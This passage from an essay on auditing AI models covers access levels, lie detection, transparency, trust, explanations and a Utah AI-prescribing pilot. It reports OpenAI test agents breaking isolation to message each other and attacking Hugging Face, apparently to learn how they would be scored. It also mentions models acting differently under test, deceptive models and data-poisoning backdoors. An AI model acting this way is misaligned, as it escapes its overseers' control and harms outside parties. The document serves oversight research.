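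Companies resist deeper access to protect trade secrets, privacy and security. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, point out that even black-box access can let outsiders work out some of a model's characteristics, extract its training data or train another model to imitate it. Someone who stole the parameters would have the whole product and could remove its safeguards. Casper and colleagues argue that technical, physical and legal measures can limit these risks. For instance, auditors could work on the company's computers under a confidentiality agreement.

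Deeper access also has a drawback for auditors, since a company that grants it can set conditions. Companies find it harder to refuse auditors who need only the access any customer can get. In *Opening AI's black box* (Scheffler, 2026), Danaé Metaxa of the University of Pennsylvania says that an audit is a rigorous way to learn how a system works "without direct access to the internals".

### Trading access for data and computing power

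Goyal and colleagues asked whether auditors could make up for limited access with more data or computing power. They simulated the auditor with a small neural network, which they trained to answer an audit question about other models. They then varied three things together:

- Access ranged from the model's final answer alone to the activations of more and more hidden layers (the layers between input and output), starting from the output end.
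- Data meant the number of queries the auditor could make.
- Compute meant the number of parameters in the auditor's own network.

The researchers trained and tested an auditor at every combination of access and data, then drew lines connecting the combinations at which auditors did equally well, like contour lines on a map. If a line joins much access and little data to little access and much data, auditors can substitute one for the other.

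The table shows the results for three audit tasks. The last two are scored by AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect auditor scores 1.

| Task | Models audited | More access | More data | More compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Error falls by 0.01–0.03 | Error falls by 0.04–0.10 if the auditor's network is large enough | Error falls by 0.02–0.10 |
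| Spot manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
| Spot lies | Four language models | First visible hidden layer adds 0.13, each further layer 0.01 or less | Adds 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 with the most data |

The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. If the triage model rated 30% of one group and 20% of another as urgent, the gap would be 0.1. An auditor who tested the model on 50 patients from each group would estimate the gap with a standard error of about 0.09, nearly as large as the gap. With 5,000 patients from each group, the standard error would be about 0.009. The auditor needs only the model's outputs to estimate the gap, so seeing inside the model adds little.

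In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The hospital's supplier could do this if it recognised an audit for surname bias. Whenever two test patients differed only in surname, it could return the first patient's rating for both. The simulated auditor did no better than guessing when it saw only the final answers, however much data or compute it had. Seeing the raw score behind each answer raised AUROC by 0.08. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the hidden layer nearest the input added another 0.05, probably because that layer retains details of the query that later layers discard.

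The third task used lies from Liars' Bench, told by models with 24 to 72 billion parameters that had been instructed to deceive. Nearly all the benefit of access came from the first hidden layer the auditor could see, the one nearest the output. With that layer and only 100 transcripts, the auditor scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 it scored with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With the layer and 3,000 transcripts, it scored 0.98. Full access raised the score by 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma, whose lies were easier to recognise from the text.

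These scores fell sharply on kinds of lie that the auditor hadn't trained on, so deep access is of limited use for detecting them. With full access and all the data, the average dropped from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind of lie the auditor did no better than guessing for two of the models. More data usually made the results on new kinds of lie slightly worse once the auditor could see hidden layers, and more access sometimes did too. Goyal and colleagues think the auditor was learning details specific to the lies it had seen.

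### From small classifiers to frontier models

The classifiers in the first two tasks had five inputs and fewer than 900 parameters each. They were small enough that Goyal and colleagues could train more than a thousand and know the right answer for each, which nobody could do with the most capable language models. The explanations for the results should carry over to those models better than the numbers. A gap between average outputs depends only on outputs, whatever the model's size, so extra queries should also help an auditor of a large model more than activations would. But the finding that about 100 queries were enough to spot manipulation is a poor guide to how many would be needed for a model that accepts any text.

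A frontier developer could also cheat in ways the experiment didn't include. The substituted answers came with the real activations for the substituted input, whereas a determined developer might invent activations to fit the query. Goyal and colleagues expect faking activations across many layers to be harder than changing one answer, but auditors would need enough data and a good enough method to detect the fakes.

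The study also doesn't directly test the argument of Casper and colleagues, because its auditors saw activations for a limited number of queries and never had the parameters. With the parameters, an auditor could run as many queries as their computers allowed, calculate attacks and fine-tune the model. Goyal and colleagues leave the study of access to parameters and training data to future work.

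### Auditing by queries alone

In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) asked a language model, GPT-6 Astra, to audit neural networks by describing what each one computed. They gave it the networks' parameters, but found that it could do the task without them. The networks had 105 to 38,401 weights and predicted whether a patient with a bleed around the brain would die within a month. Liu and Yang trained them on simulated patients and planted an unexpected relationship in most of them, such as a risk that rises only when two laboratory values are both high.

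When Astra had only the list of weights and no tools, it found the planted relationship in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights. On networks with 3,457 weights, it found one kind of relationship in only one run out of three. Once it could run calculations, it found the relationship in all 39 runs on networks that had one and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks that didn't. In 18 of these 60 runs, Astra could see only the network's predictions, and it did as well as when it had the weights.

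Another network was trained on records that omitted many deaths among women farmers over 65, as could happen if families took dying patients home. The network therefore underestimated the risk for this group, about 4% of patients. Using calculations, Astra found the group in all six runs, including three in which it used only the network's predictions. It raised one false alarm in six runs on an unbiased network. A simple search program also found the group, in under a second, but put the age limit at 70 instead of 65. Liu and Yang designed that search knowing roughly what to look for, while Astra designed its own.

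A supplier could allow an audit like this without disclosing the network's weights. But the method suits networks with a few named inputs, because an auditor can vary each one and see how the output changes. The networks in the study had at most 20 inputs, and the planted problems were simple. The results would probably hold for a triage network that used only age, pulse and blood oxygen. A model that reads patients' own words has far too many possible inputs to search this way. Astra did worst at repairing the biased network, the one task that requires access to the weights.

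### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks, some of which were impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how their tasks would be scored. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research investigated. Goyal and colleagues say this was the only external investigation.

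For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and answered seven agreed questions. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files, far more than black-box access would have given them. In one respect they had less access than an ordinary customer, because they couldn't query the main model involved, an unreleased one that accounted for about 95% of the agents. The investigation's scope excluded earlier incidents, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's planned fixes.

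The researchers couldn't read that many very long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reviewing. METR noticed no deliberate lies but couldn't rule them out. The researchers needed more time or a more reliable analyst rather than more transcripts, which fits the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026).

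METR also published a longer review in October 2026, for which two researchers spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents.

### Rules and promises

OpenAI invited the investigators voluntarily. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues explain that the law defines these narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The attack on Hugging Face happened during an evaluation, so it did not trigger the requirement.

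Goyal and colleagues also cite laws that require audits or similar assessments of automated hiring tools in New York City, companion chatbots in California and online services in the EU. These laws would not help a hospital that wanted to audit its triage model. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require audits of frontier developers. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, told reporters that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

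The White House has preferred voluntary arrangements. It has a framework for evaluating advanced models, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would see the details. In September 2026, companies signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for all AI). The White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start before they exist.

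Governments can test models themselves, but this too depends partly on companies' consent. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute in September. Government auditors don't need companies' money, but they may come under political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House recently asked officials at the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre to report informally to one of its offices, which has raised concerns about the centre's independence.

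### Who pays, and who may publish?

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. An investigator that takes no fee is still not fully independent, because it needs companies to give it access again. METR acknowledges that its researchers knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. This influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

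OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. It limited quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to 30 snippets and removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR states that, except where the report says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, but that is easier because METR listed the terms.

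A month later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the discussions who said both companies had sought significant control over publication. The companies feared evaluators working inside one laboratory could take its secrets to another. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) adds that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators and OpenAI defended cuts to protect confidential information.

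The fear of leaks is reasonable, but a trade secret can also be evidence of risk. Details of how a developer trained a model may help competitors, and they may also explain why the model misbehaved. If the developer alone decides which details to remove, readers can't tell whether it has removed the explanation.

More than 100 researchers and others proposed narrower limits in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside companies. Under its terms:

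- Companies could redact findings only through a process with a time limit, and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
- Evaluators could not have other significant business with the company or accept payment that depends on their findings.
- Their funding would have to be secure even if they reached unflattering conclusions.
- They would get the same access as the company's own senior staff who do comparable work.

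The Hugging Face investigation did not meet the last of these conditions, since the investigators couldn't query the main model.

The letter lets companies choose among independent evaluators, so a company could still favour those it expected to be lenient. Evaluators' own views can also cause distrust. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement long concerned about risks from AI. Having several evaluators with different backgrounds, as the letter recommends, would reduce both problems. It would not resolve the doubts about the science of evaluation described in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026).

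### Disclosure to everyone

Developers can also publish information for anyone to check. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 for how much they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition added new questions and new companies, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean each developer disclosed less. Companies were especially secretive about training data and how people used their models.

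*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three existing levels of openness and adds a fourth. The table lists these four levels and adds the checks that each allows.

| Level | What the developer provides | Examples | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Use of the model over the internet | GPT, Claude, Gemini | Outputs |
| Open weights | The parameters | Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek | Also activations, and the effects of changing the model |
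| Open training | Parameters, training data and method | OLMo, Apertus, Pythia | Also what is in the data, such as benchmark questions |
| Auditable training | The same, in a form others can repeat exactly | OPEN-1B | Also whether the published training produced the model |

Open training doesn't allow the last of these checks because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. A computer that keeps only three significant digits calculates (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because each small addition disappears in rounding, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. Different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, so two people who follow the same recipe get slightly different parameters. An outsider who repeated the training couldn't tell whether a mismatch came from rounding or from data the developer had secretly added.

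Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn fixed the order of every addition and made the random numbers and the sequence of data identical on any machine. They trained OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, this way and published a digital fingerprint of its state at every training step. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and check that the fingerprint matches exactly.

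The run processed 400 billion tokens at about 4.7 million per step, so it took roughly 85,000 steps. Replaying them all would take one person far too long, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to share the work. The volunteers would have to replay every step to rule out tampering. If a developer had slipped secret data into one step, checking a random 1% of the steps would have a 1% chance of catching it.

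Training this way was about five times slower than with standard software. Partly for this reason, the developers trained OPEN-1B on a tenth as many tokens as a comparable open model, and it does worse on benchmarks. The audit is also limited to pretraining. It can prove that the base model came from the published data and method, but not that either was good. If hospital records in the data showed that some patients got lower priority because of their surnames, the model could learn that bias and still pass the audit.

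### Can a model be too open?

People often trust open-source software because many programmers can read the code and find its faults. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr et al., 2026) argues that this reasoning doesn't transfer to language models. Programmers write code for people to read, but reading a model's parameters doesn't show what the model will do. The training data are too large to inspect thoroughly, and a few poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. Even if someone found those documents, the developer could say that an outsider had put them on the internet. Users of a fully open model therefore still have to trust its developer.

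OPEN-1B partly answers this objection because its users can check that the published data produced the model. Zingg and colleagues accept that such verification works for models with about a billion parameters but say it is not yet efficient enough for frontier models. Verification also doesn't help users find a backdoor hidden in the published data.

Openness can also help attackers. Those who have the parameters can cheaply remove a model's safety training and design better attacks. Knowing the data and training method can help them too. When programmers find a fault in open-source software, they can usually repair the faulty lines, but Zingg and colleagues report that quick repairs to language models are not robust, so a thorough repair would probably require expensive retraining. If people run the model on their own computers, the developer can't make them use an output filter or stop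 using the old version.

Defenders can use the same openness to find and fix weaknesses, and much of the research on reading neurons used models with published parameters, such as Llama and Qwen. A hospital that runs an open model also keeps it if the supplier withdraws the product. Zingg and colleagues recommend no single level of openness, because the best choice depends on factors such as users' expertise and their trust in the developer. For a hospital without its own experts, a closed model that independent auditors had examined from the inside might be better than an open model that nobody had examined.

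## Must people understand a model before they are justified in trusting it?

Neither the nurse nor the patient will inspect a triage model's parameters. If auditors inspect them instead, the nurse and patient will be trusting the auditors. People trust most technology this way, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone in the chain of trust has to understand how the technology works.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

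Relying on something means acting on the expectation that it will work. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) gives the example of a physician who delegates a prediction to a medical AI and accepts the result. The philosopher Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trust involves more than reliance, because people can betray someone who trusts them but can only disappoint someone who merely relies on them. Her example was Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them. On this view, a hospital that uses a triage model relies on the model and trusts the people who built, tested and sold it.

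The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long objected to the aim of increasing trust. She argues that people should trust the trustworthy and refuse to trust the rest, and that to do so they need evidence of competence, honesty and reliability. If a campaign persuaded nurses to trust a bad triage model, it would do harm.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines trust in AI only with respect to a stated contract, meaning some behaviour that people expect of the system. For example, a contract might be that the model never rates a heart attack below level two, or that it ignores surnames. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. A nurse trusts the model if she believes it can keep the contract and accepts the risk that she is wrong.

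A user's trust in a model is warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose she trusts the model because its interface looks professional. Rich companies tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so she may well be right, but her trust is still unwarranted because she would still trust the model if it got worse. Jacovi and colleagues propose testing this by measuring people's trust, changing how well the model works, and measuring their trust again. The more their trust changes with the model's performance, the more of it was warranted.

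"Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence" describes two ways in which a model's trustworthiness can cause trust. Intrinsic trust comes from seeing how the model reasons. The user must understand the model's actual reasoning and find that it matches what she already considers good reasoning, so a lay person may gain no intrinsic trust from even a very simple model of a specialist's task. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour, as judged by an expert, measured on test sets or observed in use. It is trust in the evaluation, and it is warranted only if the test cases resemble the cases in which people will later depend on the model.

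By this account, people can be justified in trusting a model that nobody understands. The remaining dispute is whether evaluations of opaque models are ever good enough to justify that trust.

### The case that results are enough

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Plausible theories have also hurt patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. If evidence of results was a better guide than theory in these cases, a hospital that rejects a more accurate model because nobody can explain it may be harming patients for the sake of an explanation of doubtful value. Some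 authors call the preference for interpretable models a "lethal prejudice", and *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) sets out to answer that charge.

Process reliabilism, a general theory in philosophy, supports the view that people can be justified in trusting a model without understanding it. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain how the process works. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek adapted the theory to computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019). They argue that a scientist can learn from a simulation too long for anyone to follow if she has grounds for thinking it reliable. They recognise four such grounds: verification and validation of the program, tests of whether the results hold when the assumptions change, the record of earlier successes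 and failures, and expert knowledge.

They think much of this extends to other uses of computers, given the right methods. It applies imperfectly to neural networks. Engineers can verify a weather simulation by comparing the program with the physical equations it is supposed to solve, but nobody wrote equations for the triage model to solve. The hospital would therefore have to rely more on the other three grounds.

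In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, John Zerilli and colleagues argue that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers can be. Judges and senior nurses act on hunches they can't fully explain, and their stated reasons may be rationalisations. If society accepts people's decisions on these terms, it should also accept those of an opaque model when at least as much information is available about the model. Psychologists have found in experiments that people do demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms, which supports part of their account.

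### Where the comparisons break down

An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule as the tablets in the trial, and testing doesn't change how it acts. A supplier, however, can change a triage model overnight. Patients can learn which words get them seen sooner, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. The hospital can deal with updates by freezing one version and testing each replacement, which would make the model more like a drug. But patients' behaviour could still change, so the hospital would also have to keep checking new cases for as long as it used the model.

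A track record also covers only conditions like those it came from. The same is true of drugs, and doctors routinely have to guess whether a trial's results apply to an older or sicker patient. Understanding how the drug works helps them guess. Likewise, a doctor who knew why the pneumonia system rated patients with asthma as low risk would not use it for triage. Defenders of opaque models reply that a hospital could also discover the problem by testing the system on the exact decision it would be used for. It could, but people can test only for changes they have thought of, and understanding a system can help them find out which changes matter.

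The argument from consistency is weakest where it assumes that two equally opaque decision-makers deserve equal confidence. A medical exam samples only a few hundred questions, but it is good evidence of a young doctor's ability because human minds are alike. People who can diagnose a heart attack from a tidy description can generally also do it from a misspelled one. We can't assume the same of a model. A popular model's blind spot also affects every hospital that uses it, while a doctor's affects only her own patients. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a double standard, and specify two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people. The differences in generality and scale are reasons to demand more evidence about models than about doctors, but they don't show that the evidence has to be an explanation.

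The argument that does call for explanations concerns the people affected by a model's decisions. A patient who waits four hours may have a right to know why, even if the model is right 99% of the time. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases such a right on what she calls informed self-advocacy, which requires people to know the rules that govern them so that they can act on them and object when someone applies them wrongly. If the model gave the patient a four because it misread "no feeling in my arm" as "no pain in my arm", he could correct the mistake at once, but only if somebody told him about it. An accuracy figure for patients in general cannot substitute for an explanation of his own case.

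The right to an explanation has limits. The nurse could satisfy it with her own reasons if she made the decision herself rather than confirming the model's. It matters less when people choose the system freely and can leave it. An unfaithful explanation doesn't satisfy it, because contesting a made-up reason wastes the patient's time.

### An AI that prescribes acne cream

In October 2026 Utah began to test how far an AI system's track record can justify less review by physicians. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes a one-year pilot by the company Nolla Health. Patients upload photographs of their faces and answer questions, and an AI system analyses the images and recommends a treatment. Physicians approve each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes to a pharmacy. In the next stage the system issues prescriptions itself and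 physicians review them afterwards. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, says this stage covers the first 500 prescriptions, while the company's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL it covers about the next 500 patients. After that, physicians check only a sample. Becker's Hospital Review reported that the sample is weekly, while the state describes a monthly sample of at least 10%.

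If the reviewing physicians find no serious mistake in 500 patients, that is useful evidence, because a system that made such a mistake with one patient in 100 would have less than a 1% chance of achieving this result. By the rule of three, though, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 600 patients in every 100,000. A mistake that happens once in 10,000 patients would have only a 5% chance of appearing among the 500.

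The 0.6% also assumes that physicians notice every mistake and that all patients are alike. The table shows what happens without those assumptions.

| Clean record | Rate of serious mistakes it cannot rule out (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients | 3% |
| 500 patients, if physicians notice every mistake | 0.6% |
| 500 patients, if physicians notice half of the mistakes | 1.2% |
| 25 patients with one particular skin type, out of the 500 | 11% |

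Physicians could easily miss some mistakes, since they may be looking at the same photographs as the system, and people who see a recommendation first tend to agree with it. A physician can also agree with a recommendation that turns out badly for the patient, so the weekly check-ins that Nolla requires are important. Fadul says the company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. That would lower the bound a great deal if the results were clean and the cases resembled Utah's patients, but he did not report the results.

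The official standard does not require a clean record. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage, and a company can apply to move to the next stage once the physicians agree with the AI at least 95% of the time and the AI has missed no "hard stops", the rules that exclude certain patients. If the physicians agreed with the AI on exactly 95 of 100 prescriptions, the long-run rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%.

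Once physicians review only a sample of cases, they will still find common faults quickly but may miss rare ones. If the system treats 2,000 patients a month and physicians check 200 of them, a faulty update that causes errors in 2% of prescriptions has a 98% chance of appearing in the first month's sample. An update that causes an error in one prescription in 500 has a 33% chance, and would affect about four patients that month. In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), the consumer group Public Citizen similarly warns that human review in Utah's pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

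None of this makes the pilot unreasonable, because Utah doesn't rely on the record alone. The system can prescribe only low-risk creams and gels. Fixed rules block or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne, although the pregnancy rule works only if the patient knows she is pregnant and says so. A patient can ask for a human physician at any time. People understand these limits even if they don't understand the network, and the limits keep the harm from most mistakes small. The state's principle is to be more reluctant to test a use as the harm from a wrong answer becomes greater and harder to undo.

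The record would not transfer to other uses. Fadul hopes to treat patients from the age of 13, and sees promise in areas such as urinary tract infections and influenza. Results from five hundred adults with acne would be very little evidence of how well the AI would treat a child with a fever. Utah seems to have accepted this point in an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions. The whole pilot could originally advance after 250 prescriptions, but now each group of medicines needs 250 of its own. With ten equally common groups, the old rule would have let each group advance after about 25 prescriptions, too few to rule out an error rate of one in ten.

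Physicians also resisted that earlier pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) answers a letter signed by 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the letter strongly recommended suspending the pilot. Sunil describes some experts, including the University of Pennsylvania physician Eric Bressman, as open to AI prescribing if the systems meet standards comparable to those for doctors. Because doctors qualify by training and examination, without having to explain how their neurons work, this condition calls for better extrinsic evidence.

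Utah also keeps people accountable. Every prescription carries a licensed physician's name. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) prohibits Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service, and states that the arrangement is not a state endorsement. In Baier's terms, patients can rely on the software but reserve their trust for the people accountable for it.

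### Do explanations help people rely on the right answers?

People rely on an AI system well when they follow it where it is right and overrule it where it is wrong. Explanations are supposed to help them do this, but average accuracy is a poor measure of whether they do. Suppose the triage model is right 80% of the time, and a nurse who overrules it gives the right rating 60% of the time. Without explanations, nurses accept 80% of its correct ratings and 50% of its wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 90% and 70%. Their overall accuracy rises slightly, from 79.6% to 80.4%, although they now overrule only 30% of the model's mistakes instead of 50%.

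In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. Earlier studies had reported that explanations improved people's decisions, but in those studies the AI was more accurate than the people, so anything that made people follow it would have helped. Bansal and colleagues had people judge whether reviews of beer and books were positive and answer questions from a law school admission test, tasks on which the people and the AI were about equally accurate. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw explanations, such as highlighted words. People working with the AI could do better than either alone, but explanations did not add to that improvement.

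The explanations might be to blame, since they came from outside the model and could have been unfaithful. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues avoided this problem, also in 2021, by showing people the model itself. In their experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that computed a weighted sum of either two or eight facts about each apartment. Only some participants saw the weights. Those who saw the weights of the two-fact model were better at predicting its output, but they didn't follow its good predictions more closely. People who could see a model's weights were also worse at noticing its large mistakes on unusual apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded them. These results are a problem for Rudin's case against explaining black boxes,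 because a readable model helps only if people use what they read. They don't refute that case, since an expert with time to study the weights might do much better than a participant in a short online task.

Language models make the problem worse because they explain everything fluently. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues varied whether a language model's answers to factual questions came with explanations and with sources. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources and self-contradictory explanations reduced reliance on incorrect answers. Mark Steyvers and colleagues also reported in 2025 that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's confidence, people became better at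 telling right answers from wrong ones.

In a larger trial, published in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public a task close to triage: they read medical scenarios and said what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. The language models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in less than 34.5%, no better than a control group who used any source they liked. The trial didn't test explanations, but it shows that a model's accuracy on its own can be a poor guide to how well people do when they use it. Hatherley and colleagues make a similar point in reply to the charge of lethal prejudice. They argue that the benefit to patients depends on what doctors and patients do with a system's output, so a more accurate model could still lead to worse care.

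Some explanations do help people catch an AI's mistakes. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with a simulated AI in five studies published in 2023. They proposed that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. When a maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's route easy to check, people followed fewer wrong suggestions. Sources may help for the same reason, since a reader can open and check them. A triage model's sentence about indigestion gives the nurse nothing to check. If the model instead listed the symptoms it had taken from the patient's message, she could compare the list with the message and see that it left out the pain in his arm, without knowing how the model turned the list into a four.
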